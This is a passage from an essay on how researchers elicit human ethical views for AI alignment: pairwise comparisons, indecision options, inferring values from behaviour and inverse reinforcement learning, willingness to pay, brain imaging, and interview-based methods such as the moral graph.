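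The other approach is to ask each person more questions. In a project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, many participants answered as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted about 90% of their comparisons. The participants were donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, who had good reason to take the questions seriously. Few members of the public would answer 100 questions about car accidents with the same care. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) avoids the shortage of data per person by fitting one model to each country's Moral Machine answers and letting the models vote. This gives each model far more data, but the models represent countries rather than individuals.

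### Choosing the next question

Researchers can also learn more from each answer by choosing the questions carefully. Suppose a researcher believes a participant values one dependent at between 0 and 16 years of life. She could first offer a choice between a patient with one dependent and a patient who would gain eight more years. If the participant chooses the patient with the dependent, the value is above eight years, so she should next ask about 12 years. Four such answers narrow the range to a single year. If she picked questions at random, she would often ask about one year or 15, where the answer is easier to predict and so less informative.

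When there are several features and some random error in the answers, a computer has to narrow down the possible weights. In their simulations for *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) used a standard technique in which the computer keeps a sample of possible weights that fit the answers so far. It then looks for a question for which different weights in the sample predict clearly different answers, asks it, and updates the sample. This reduces the number of questions needed as long as the method's assumptions are roughly right. But if this participant values dependents more when the patient is young, and the model doesn't allow for that, the computer will never choose questions to test for it.

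### Comparing responses from language models

Language model developers have a harder problem, because a chatbot's response doesn't come with a list of features. In OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec, each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, one from GPT-4o and three that OpenAI had generated to cover a realistic range of opinions. Each ranking gives six pairwise comparisons, so a participant provided between 30 and 120, far more than a typical visitor to Moral Machine. Participants also wrote their own criteria for a good response.

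Researchers still had to work out which principles lay behind the rankings. The reasoning model that proposed changes to the Model Spec could test whether those changes improved agreement with the participants, but it missed things that a human reader caught. For one conversation, a researcher inferred that participants would want the AI to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. But human review is hard to scale, and OpenAI admits that deciding whether comments on one conversation support a general rule "is not an exact science".

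The choice of responses matters as much as the number of comparisons. If both responses are equally cautious, we can't learn from a person's choice between them how much she values caution. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than language models' responses did. The usual way of collecting comparisons therefore cannot detect some of people's preferences. For Community Alignment, a dataset that Meta first released in 2025, Zhang and colleagues changed how they generated candidate responses to give annotators more distinct options. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons.

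Later projects have tried to get closer to the values behind the choices. OpenAI's CoVal dataset pairs prompts on sensitive subjects with criteria that participants wrote for each prompt, describing what they wanted a model to do and avoid. When two people prefer different responses, researchers can look in these criteria for the values that divide them. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) instead generated artificial comparisons from answers to a values survey covering 92 countries. This gives much wider coverage, but nobody in those countries made the choices. The comparisons are only as accurate as the guess about what someone with given survey answers would choose, so they are weak evidence that people's principles hold up in concrete cases.

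OpenAI also recognises that its participants judged each behaviour in isolation, a problem that more data of the same kind would not fix. Someone could approve of an erotic story without considering children's safety, or of a persuasive political message without considering what happens when an AI writes millions of them.

### Priorities about the whole rule

Flanigan and Si turn this worry into a mathematical argument. They assume that a person can have several, possibly conflicting, priorities for how an automated system should decide. Some apply to each case separately, such as saving the larger group. Others apply to the overall pattern of decisions, such as ensuring that no group bears most of the harm. To apply the second kind to one case, a person needs to know what the system does in all the others, which a pairwise comparison doesn't show.

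Their simplest example has two identical goods to give to two people, Ann and Ben. Suppose you want the worse-off person to do as well as possible, so you want each of them to get one good. When someone asks you who should get the first, your answer is Ann if Ben will get the second, and Ben if Ann will. If you don't know who will get the second, these opposing reasons are equally strong, so your concern for equality gives you no reason to choose either person. The same is true when someone asks you about the second good.

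Now suppose Ann is your sister, and you also give family a little weight, say 10% against 90% for equality. Equality gives you no reason to prefer either person on any single question, so you answer both based on family and tend to choose Ann. A researcher who fits a standard model to your answers will conclude that you favour your family and will recommend giving both goods to Ann. On Flanigan and Si's scale, that rule scores 0.10 by your own priorities, whereas giving one good to each person scores 0.95.

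Flanigan and Si prove that this can happen no matter how many comparisons the researcher collects. When a priority cancels out in every case, a person who holds it gives the same pattern of answers as someone who doesn't, though her answers may look noisier. Any weight for the priority from zero to just under 100% would fit the data equally well. A better statistical method would not help, because the answers don't contain the information needed to determine the weight.

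Other priorities do affect people's answers, but in a misleading way. Suppose you think Ann should get about 55% of the goods and Ben 45%. With two goods, the closest possible split is one each. But giving both to Ben would be slightly worse than giving both to Ann, so when someone asks about either good on its own, you lean towards Ann. A standard model would treat that slight preference as a rule and again give her everything, even though each of your answers was reasonable and you wanted something close to an even split.

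Flanigan and Si also show that proportionality and equal treatment of similar people can cancel out completely, as equality does in the first example. These are among the most common ideas about fairness, so the result matters for any system that makes many decisions about many people. The result depends on the assumption that people treat every possible pattern of other decisions alike when they answer. A real participant might assume that the system will behave as hospitals do now, and choose an old patient because she thinks old patients usually lose out. Her concern for fairness would then affect her answer, but a researcher who didn't know her assumption would probably mistake it for a preference for old people. The examples in which priorities vanish completely are also very small, and the cancellation may only be partial in larger problems.

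### When people would rather flip a coin

Most comparison studies also force people to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also ask for a coin flip. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers (30%).

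Participants who wanted to flip a coin between two patients apparently leaned toward one of them but didn't think that preference should settle the matter. In the group that had to choose a patient, 83% of votes went to the more popular one. In the group that could also choose a coin flip, the more popular patient's share was 77% if the flips are divided equally between the patients and 89% if the flips are ignored. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both ways of treating indecision. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, the figures imply that people who wanted to flip a coin chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to decide, rather than the 50% expected if they had no preference.

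In one example, participants decide which of two patients gets a kidney. The patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When participants have to choose, they overwhelmingly pick the patient who drinks less, but most flip a coin if they can. A model trained on the forced choices would learn that one extra drink a week is reason enough to deny someone a kidney, though few participants seem to have believed that.

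McElfresh and colleagues then compared several explanations of indecision. People might be undecided because:

- the two options are too similar in value
- both options are bad, or both are so good that rejecting either is painful
- each option is better in some respect

The researchers turned these explanations into formulas and fitted them to the answers of people who each judged 40 pairs of patients. No formula worked for everyone. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the formula based on similar value was the best fit for 27%, and the one based on two good options for 21%. The formula in which people are undecided unless one option is better in every respect was never the best fit. For 10%, the best formula was one in which people flip a coin when the options differ greatly, which is hard to make sense of. The researchers fitted each formula to only 20 answers per person,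 so the exact percentages don't mean much. Still, it seems clear that people mean different things when they ask for a coin flip.

### Simulating indecision

Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference from conflict. People are indifferent when no priority gives them much reason to choose either option, as in a choice between running over a plastic bag and an old sandwich. They are conflicted when strong priorities pull in opposite directions, as may happen in a choice between your mother and a thousand strangers. This idea of conflict combines the two explanations that did best among McElfresh and colleagues' participants, because the reasons on both sides are strong and nearly equal.

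This part of the argument relies on simulations instead of proofs. The simulations used 40 sets of true weights on five features, and a computer estimated each set from answers to pairwise comparisons. They left out priorities about the whole rule. When the simulated people were undecided but had to answer, they tossed a coin, followed their most important priority, or chose the candidate most like themselves. The computer had no record of this indecision and treated every answer as an ordinary preference.

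The errors in the learned weights were between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error, but their average effect on decisions was much smaller. Choosing the most similar candidate led to the largest average loss, which was only 2.6% of the value at stake in a typical decision. In the worst single decision, the loss was 17% to 39% of the largest amount that could be at stake. A designer who cares about the average outcome might accept these errors, but someone who wants to report what a person values, or who worries about rare and serious cases, should not.

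Letting the simulated people report that they were undecided made learning much faster. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error in the weights (at most 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. Forcing people to choose left an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even when the computer had the right model of how they answered. Discarding the undecided answers left an error of 0.34. Separating conflict from indifference, instead of offering a single "undecided" option, made almost no difference, which is useful because the distinction might be hard to explain in a survey.

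A researcher can estimate a participant's values more precisely from a report of indecision than from a choice. If a participant chooses a patient with a dependent over one who would gain ten more years of life, the researcher learns that she values the dependent at more than ten years, which could mean 11 or 40. If she can't decide, the value is probably close to ten.

It is uncertain how much of this gain would carry over to real people. Flanigan and Si note that their simulated people report indecision accurately, while real participants might use the option to avoid thinking. The gains may also depend on the computer choosing the questions, and forced answers did better when indecision was extremely common. In the main comparison, the computer was also given the model of how indecision arose. It learned almost as fast when it had to estimate how easily people became undecided, but every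 simulated person still followed the same basic model. McElfresh and colleagues' participants didn't all follow one model, and a computer that treated every coin flip as a close call would misread those who flipped for other reasons. There is still a strong case for offering the option, because without it a survey records firm preferences that people don't have.

### Asking for the priorities

Some priorities cannot be inferred from choices about single cases, even when people can answer "undecided", so Flanigan and Si suggest asking about them directly. A researcher would first ask a person to describe in her own words how the system should and should not behave. The researcher would turn each priority into a formula that scores whole rules, then ask comparison questions to estimate how much each priority matters to her. After each choice, she could explain her reasons. If she mentioned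 a new priority, the researcher would add it and reinterpret her earlier answers.

In the example of Ann and Ben, a researcher who knew that you wanted a 55–45 split would understand why you leaned towards Ann and would not conclude that she should get everything. You could also check and correct the list of priorities, which you couldn't easily do with 23 numerical weights.

Flanigan and Si have not tried the procedure on people, and they expect the translation from words to formulas to be a weak point. "Don't put all the harm on one group" could mean equal numbers of deaths, equal risk per person or a limit on the worst-off group's losses. The procedure also can't measure how much weight a participant gives to a priority, such as equality, if it cancels out in every case and so affects none of their answers. To measure that, a researcher would need a different kind of question, such as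 which of two complete policies is better, one that saves 1,000 patients, nearly all of them young, or one that saves 950 from every age group. These are still concrete choices, but the participant would have to judge a thousand cases at once, and people may be no surer about those than about principles.

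## Reading ethical views from behaviour

The main argument for reading ethical views from behaviour is that people give something up when they act on a view, so they have less reason to exaggerate. A participant gives up nothing by choosing a policy on a screen or ticking a box to say that farm animals deserve better lives. A shopper who pays an extra pound for free-range eggs every week for ten years gives up more than £500, and her motive is probably not to impress a researcher.

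Data on behaviour is also plentiful, because shops, banks and phones record what billions of people do, including people who would never answer a survey about ethics. A car could record more of its owner's decisions in a week than the 14 a typical visitor made on the Moral Machine website, and no researcher's wording would influence the owner.

Acting on an ethical view can require giving something up, which makes acts more credible than words but also harder to interpret. A shopper who buys the cheaper eggs may care as much about hens as one who buys the more expensive eggs, but have less money.

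### What ethicists eat

A more basic objection is that people often do things they think are wrong. A man who lies to his wife about an affair doesn't usually believe such lies are fine.

Professors of ethics are an interesting test because they have spent longer than most people working out what is right. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed several hundred American professors in a study published in 2014. About 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other departments. When asked whether they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, 37% of the ethicists said yes, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors outside philosophy.

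The 37% could all have come from the 40% who saw nothing wrong with eating meat, so these figures don't prove that any ethicist ate something they condemned. Comparing the groups is more informative. Ethicists and professors outside philosophy differed by 41 percentage points in their opinions but by only eight in what they ate at dinner, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Someone who saw only what they ate would conclude that the two groups had similar views on eating meat.

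Someone who favours inferring views from behaviour could reply that what the ethicists eat shows their real view. This is possible, but it needs an argument, because they may have felt guilty about the meal, or they may support laws against factory farming that would make their own food more expensive.

### From choices to goals

Economists have a well-developed theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. The idea goes back to Paul Samuelson in the 1930s and 1940s. If you buy apples when you could have afforded pears, you reveal that you prefer apples. To be consistent, you shouldn't buy pears on another day when the apples are just as affordable. If all your choices are consistent in this way, an economist can describe you as maximising a single score, without asking you anything.

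Inferring preferences from choices is often good enough for predicting what people will buy. Using it to learn what they value requires assuming that people choose what they prefer. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this assumption an often acceptable approximation, but they point out that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail. For example, a student who oversleeps and misses an exam has not shown that they wanted to miss it.

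Inverse reinforcement learning applies a similar idea to long sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a program learns to earn a high total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. This can work better than copying the behaviour, because a goal can carry over to new situations. For example, a car that imitates its owner will brake too late whenever she does, but it could drive better than she can if it learned that she wants to arrive quickly without hitting anyone.

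Early versions looked for the reward function under which the person's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. It is now more common to assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better action but sometimes slip. The probability of an action is then proportional to e raised to the power of its value. With only two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. If a driver takes the motorway on 19 mornings out of 20 and a slower, less polluting road on the other, the motorway's estimated value to her is higher than the other road's by the natural logarithm of 19, or about 2.9.

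The formula treats her lapses as random, but people repeat many of their mistakes. If she takes the motorway because she always leaves home late, a habit she wishes she could break, the program will interpret that habit as a strong preference. Some researchers have therefore built particular weaknesses, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, into their models and tried to estimate those weaknesses and the person's goals together.

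### One dinner, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann examine what happens when a program makes no assumption about how rational a person is and tries to learn that from behaviour as well. They split the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which is the goal, and a planner, which is whatever turns goals into actions. The planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and weaknesses. A pair of these fits the evidence if the planner, given that reward function, produces the behaviour that the program observed:

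planner(reward function) = observed behaviour

Suppose a professor's canteen offers beef or beans, and she always has the beef. At least three pairs fit:

| Her goal | How she turns goals into actions | What she eats |
|---|---|---|
| Beef scores 1, beans 0 | She picks the option with the highest score | Beef |
| Beef scores −1, beans 0 | She picks the option with the lowest score | Beef |
| Everything scores 0 | She takes the beef whatever her goal is | Beef |

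Suppose a program tries to infer a professor's goal from the fact that she eats beef at dinner. She could be rational and want beef, she could want to avoid beef and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants, or she could have no goal at all. Watching more dinners will not show which explanation is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof holds even if the program already knows what she would do in every possible situation. Any goal, including the abolition of farming, fits her behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores goals and simply chooses the beef.

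Scientists constantly face this kind of problem, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Once a program contains the professor's behaviour, each explanation in the table takes only a few more instructions, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

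A realistic explanation is longer. Perhaps she thinks eating meat is wrong but eats it anyway when she is tired or her colleagues are having it. The program would have to specify how much tiredness and her colleagues' choices each affect her. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account of a person's biases would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

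Even if the program found the realistic explanation, it would also find one in which her goal is the exact opposite and her planner is reversed to match. Reversing both takes hardly any extra code, so the program cannot use simplicity to tell what she wants from its opposite. This could matter a great deal for an AI acting on her behalf, because whatever it does, some goal that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

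Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, because nobody has a formal definition of "realistic". The conjecture is plausible, since people have long tried and failed to find a simple theory of human irrationality.

To break the tie, the program needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. Assuming that people usually choose what serves their goals rules out the second and third professors. If she orders beans when she books lunch a week ahead but switches to beef at the counter, the program can treat the beef as a lapse by assuming that people tend to overvalue immediate pleasures.

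Her behaviour can't supply these assumptions. The same switch would also fit a woman who sees nothing wrong with beef but orders beans in advance because she likes to think of herself as virtuous. If she says afterwards that she was weak, that is more behaviour, and it counts as evidence of her goal only if the program already assumes that people tend to mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no set of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be.

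People often agree when they judge one another's goals and weaknesses, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. But they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

A designer can safely rule out that the professor is trying to avoid beef and failing every time through incompetence, since nobody seriously thinks that. It is harder to decide whether she thinks eating meat is wrong but is weak-willed, or is content to eat meat and likes to sound principled. People who know her might disagree about this, and a designer who assumes one or the other is partly deciding what her view is.

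Even a program that recovered a person's reward function perfectly would still have to separate her ethical principles from her personal desires, because a reward function covers everything that motivates her. Sen objected to giving each person a single preference ordering for the same reason.

### Real and imagined shocks

Experiments give a better idea of how far words and acts diverge. In the first study in *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), each participant received £20 and met a stranger who was apparently about to get 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, the participant could spend less than £1 to reduce it or the full £1 to cancel it. At the end, a random multiplier could turn the remaining money into as much as £200. Participants felt a mild sample shock and watched the stranger's hand react on what they thought was live video. The stranger was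 working with the researchers, and the video was a recording of shocks given earlier.

The 20 people who did this for real kept an average of £12.52, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. They said they would keep an average of £1.53, and only 7% said they would keep any of the money. These averages imply that people would pay about 37p to protect a stranger from each real shock, but about 92p when they only imagine the choice. When the researchers described the task to 88 others, 74% predicted the opposite, that participants would keep less money when the shocks were real.

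In a second study by FeldmanHall and colleagues, fifteen people went through the same procedure as the first group, meeting the stranger and feeling the sample shock, but knew that the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept almost exactly as much as the people with real money. Like the people who read the short description, they had nothing at stake, so real stakes can't explain why these two groups differed. The details of the situation seem to have made the difference, perhaps by making it easier to imagine wanting the money. These groups were small, but if the result holds, a researcher could make stated answers much more like behaviour just by describing the case more fully.

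Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, studied a choice that did not involve money. Psychology students came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. The researchers told them that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% did not press the button. Among 83 students who only read about it, 34% said they would not press it.

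People in this experiment were more willing to cause harm for a better overall result when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical, even though they had nothing to gain. So selfishness doesn't always explain why people act differently from how they say they would.

The students had also rated ten imaginary dilemmas, such as variants of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. These ratings predicted what students said they would do about the mice but didn't significantly predict what they did. However, students who favoured minimising harm in the imaginary dilemmas had fewer doubts about their real decision and felt less discomfort. This is a reason not to discard the ratings, since they seem to have measured something that affected how students experienced the choice.

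The evidence that the ratings failed to predict behaviour is weaker than it first seemed. Other psychologists pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ significantly, and when they tested for a significant difference, they found none. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, agreed that the study was too small to settle the matter. The students were also, on average, 55% sure that no shocks would occur, so the real choice was still partly hypothetical to them.

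Later experiments have found a link between answers to hypothetical dilemmas and behaviour. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn and other colleagues had 794 participants face three human volunteers, two of whom would get a painful shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. Answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted what people did, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in an essay for general readers, *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) had 301 people who had answered trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier decide which of several strangers would lose a $1 bonus. Those who had consistently minimised deaths in the earlier dilemmas were about 13 percentage points more likely to minimise losses consistently. That is a respectable result after so long, though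 a dollar is a small stake and the money belonged to other people.

The experiment with human volunteers also shows why the same act can be hard to interpret. Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third changed their decision the second time. Most of those who switched explained that they wanted to share the pain around, a stable principle that a researcher looking only at the button presses might mistake for unreliability. Some of those who did nothing objected to causing harm, some preferred to leave the outcome to fate, and some thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other.

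There is a larger problem with using any of these experiments to choose between words and acts. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked people what they would do, and the question about imaginary mice was of the same kind. A person can predict her own conduct badly while knowing exactly what she thinks is right. Someone who kept £12 may have thought throughout that she ought to give it up. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2015), in *Do as I say, don't do as I do*, come closer to comparing ethics with conduct. Many people judge that whether it is permissible to harm one person to save several depends on how the harm comes about. Gold and colleagues found that these differences in judgment did not carry over into real decisions, so a record of the decisions would have missed a distinction that people draw when they think about right and wrong.

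### Putting a price on a principle

Unlike votes and rankings, behaviour seems to show how strongly people care. If one person gives up £5 to protect a forest and another gives up £500, the second apparently cares more. Economists call the most a person would give up for something their willingness to pay. They estimate it from purchases, donations and, where there is no market, surveys.

Rich people can pay more, so adding up the money gives their views more weight. Suppose one person earns £20,000 a year and offers £20 to protect the forest, while another earns £2 million and offers £1,000 to have it cleared. The second person's view gets 50 times as much weight, although she offered 0.05% of her income and the first person offered 0.1%. Dividing by income is a rough correction, because it assumes that losing 1% of your income hurts equally at every income level. It probably hurts more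 if you already struggle to pay for food.

Another problem is that the amount people say they would pay often has little to do with the size of the benefit. In 1992, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch reported a telephone survey in Vancouver. They asked some people what they would pay for a broad package of environmental services that included preparing for disasters, and others what they would pay for only rescue equipment and trained staff, a small part of that package. The two groups offered similar amounts on average. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were offering money for the good feeling of supporting a worthy cause, which they called "the purchase of moral satisfaction". A small project can provide this feeling about as well as a large one.

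Economists who defend these surveys replied that the descriptions were vague and that people usually offer more money for larger benefits when a survey is well designed. But if Kahneman and Knetsch are even partly right, a designer can't convert the offers into weights. Someone who would pay $20 to save either 2,000 or 200,000 birds values each bird at one cent or a hundredth of a cent, depending on which question she is asked. Real donations may have the same problem, since people can also donate to feel good.

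Some people hold values that they refuse to trade for any benefit. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied these protected values in 1997 by asking people whether acts such as destroying natural forests could ever be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. People who said no often also thought that destroying a little was as wrong as destroying a lot, and often became angry at the suggestion of a trade.

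Willingness to pay is a poor measure of the views of people who object to paying on principle. A woman who thinks nobody should have to pay to keep a forest standing may answer "zero", just as someone who doesn't care about the forest would. Survey researchers often classify answers like hers as protests and exclude them, so a person with one of the strongest views in the sample can have no influence on the result.

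Baron later argued that many of these refusals are less absolute than they sound. In experiments published in 2000, he and Sarah Leshner asked people to think of counterexamples to their own protected values, and many then dropped the claim that no benefit could be large enough. People were also more willing to accept a trade when the harm was small or unlikely. For example, someone who says that no benefit could justify wiping out a species might still accept a one-in-a-million risk to an obscure beetle species for a vaccine that would save thousands of children.

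This suggests that some protected values are very strong preferences that people express as rules. If so, giving them a large but finite weight would misreport them less than Baum feared. But a person who gives way under questioning may have changed her mind or just run out of replies, and not everyone gives way. A researcher should at least ask the follow-up question before recording a view as infinitely strong, and should believe the people who still refuse.

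### Looking in the brain

Baum lists brain imaging as a possible way to measure ethical views. It is appealing because people can't easily fake a scan, and it might detect reactions they don't express in words or actions. The usual method, functional magnetic resonance imaging, tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of which brain regions are more active.

FeldmanHall's team also ran the shock task with people in a scanner. According to Science News' *Shocking experiment shows talk is cheap*, 96% of participants gave shocks for real money. They kept an average of £15.77 when they could see only the other person's hand and £11.55 when they could also see the face. Real choices produced more activity than imaginary ones in parts of the insula, a region researchers associate with emotion. This is evidence that people process real and imaginary choices differently, which a record of the choices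 alone could not show.

An active insula doesn't show that a participant thought she was doing wrong. Suppose that the region is active in 80% of people who feel moral disgust at what they are doing and in 30% of people who don't, and that 20% of participants feel it. Then out of 100 participants, 16 feel moral disgust and have an active insula, and 24 have an active insula without feeling it. A participant with an active insula therefore has only a 16 / 40, or 40%, chance of feeling moral disgust.

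These figures are invented, but the insula really is active in many tasks. In 2011, a newspaper column claimed that people literally love their iPhones, citing as evidence that the sound of one ringing activated the insula. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack and dozens of colleagues replied that the region is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies.

Even if a brain scan could show for certain that someone feels disgust, it would not show that the person thinks something is wrong. A medical student can feel disgust at an operation and still think it is right to perform it. Researchers can do better by training software to recognise patterns across the whole brain instead of relying on one region. But to learn which pattern goes with thinking that something is wrong, they have to scan people who say they think it is wrong, so any errors in what those people say will affect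 the software's results.

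## Drawing out reasons in interviews

People who make the same choices may have different reasons. Suppose two people would both give a kidney to whichever patient has waited longer. One thinks people should respect a queue, while the other assumes that whoever has waited longer is sicker. If a patient close to death then joins the list, the first will make her wait and the second will move her to the front. A researcher could not have predicted this difference from their earlier choices, but could have by asking why they made them.

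Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, give the example of three people who mark the same point on a scale of opposition to immigration. The first has had trouble finding a flat and blames a housing shortage. The second speaks warmly of his immigrant colleagues but draws his own distinction between "sustainable" and "excessive" immigration. The third absorbed the view from her family and has little to say about it. A large housebuilding programme might win over the first person but not the other two. Survey writers would probably not have thought to list the second person's distinction as an answer.

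### Twenty conversations about kidneys

The kidney studies described earlier inferred people's principles from their choices. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked people to explain their reasoning. They interviewed 20 Americans online, first asking which facts about a patient should and should not matter. Participants then chose which patient should get a kidney in each of three pairs, giving their reasons as they went. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, dependents and time on the waiting list. For the first pair, the interviewer chose two features the participant had just called relevant and had each favor a different patient.

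People often cared about the same feature for different reasons. Some considered a patient's drinking because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held patients responsible for past behavior. A patient who gave up drinking years ago might satisfy the first group but not the second.

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because she thought the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, after hearing that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

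A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, can't represent either rule. It has to give the second dependent the same value as the first. If the first is worth 0.5 to someone and the second nothing, the fitted weight will fall somewhere in between, perhaps at 0.25, and be wrong for both. Collecting more answers would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Some participants also compared years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. A linear model can't represent that approach, because it lets enough dependents outweigh any number of years.

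The researcher can repair these faults if she knows about them. For example, she can replace "number of dependents" with "any dependents" for people who consider only whether someone has dependents. She would struggle to identify those people from a dozen or so choices each, but an interviewer can ask them.

Four participants changed their opinion about whether a feature mattered. One had said that a patient's working hours should not count, then realized while comparing two patients that being able to work might be a sign of a good quality of life. The usual models assume that a single set of weights explains all of a person's answers. If someone changes their mind halfway through the questions, the fitted weight will be an average of their old and new views.

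Six participants expressed uncertainty, and some said that more information might change their decision. A model based on the Bradley-Terry formula gives probabilities, so it can represent a close decision, but it can't represent that a participant lacks a relevant fact. If someone pictures the dependents as toddlers in one question and as teenagers in another, her answers will vary, and the model will treat the variation as random error.

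Keswani and colleagues interviewed few people and asked each about only three pairs, so they couldn't test whether richer models would predict choices better. They also took the second and third pairs from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers on seeing the same pair again, so doubt is probably less common in ordinary cases. Most participants said that weighing up the features described their approach well, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Choices are better for estimating those weights, once an interviewer has found out what people are weighing.

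### From a conversation to a moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, went further and tried to turn interviews into something a developer could train an AI on. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

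A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If she answered with a rule or a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing the rule protects, when she had lived by it herself, or whom she admired for doing so. It kept returning to what she pays attention to when making such a choice. From her answers it wrote a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to. A card called "Igniting Curiosity" lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. The participant could ask for changes until she was satisfied. In the end, 97% of participants got a card. When a new card seemed to match an existing one, the system showed her the existing card instead and asked how well it represented her.

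In the second stage, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who move from one value to another. In one, someone who wanted to instil discipline realises that the point of discipline was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can be a stronger motive for it. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser, with "not sure" as an option. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that context, such as giving advice about motivation. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

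To find the best-supported value in each context, they used PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. PageRank passes support along the arrows, so if people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, D gains from the votes for A as well as from its own.

The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the median participant took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by the process. On abortion, the most common value among women who had considered having one was "Informed Autonomy". It rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a plain count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance, but one value on one topic is weak evidence for that.

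They also showed participants where their own value had been placed, between one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. Of these participants, 89% thought the position was fair. At one point the researchers describe this as people endorsing the wiser value over their own, which is a stronger claim, because someone can think a vote was fair and still disagree with the result.

### Whose idea of wisdom?

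I think asking which value is wiser brings in the designers' own moral standard. Klingefjord and colleagues define that standard openly. You consider one value wiser than another in a context if, once you have learned to choose by it, you no longer need the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against further values. The idea comes from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, and many people would accept it. But it favours values that can be balanced. Someone who thinks that God's commands settle the matter has a protected value, and would not agree that a value which weighs obedience against other things is wiser.

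Participants can vote no, which limits the designers' influence, but GPT-4 selects the pairs, chooses the direction of each story, and writes it so that the change looks like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much. Researchers could test this by writing each story in both directions and showing each version to half the participants. If both halves said that the person had become wiser, the arrows would reflect how persuasively GPT-4 writes.

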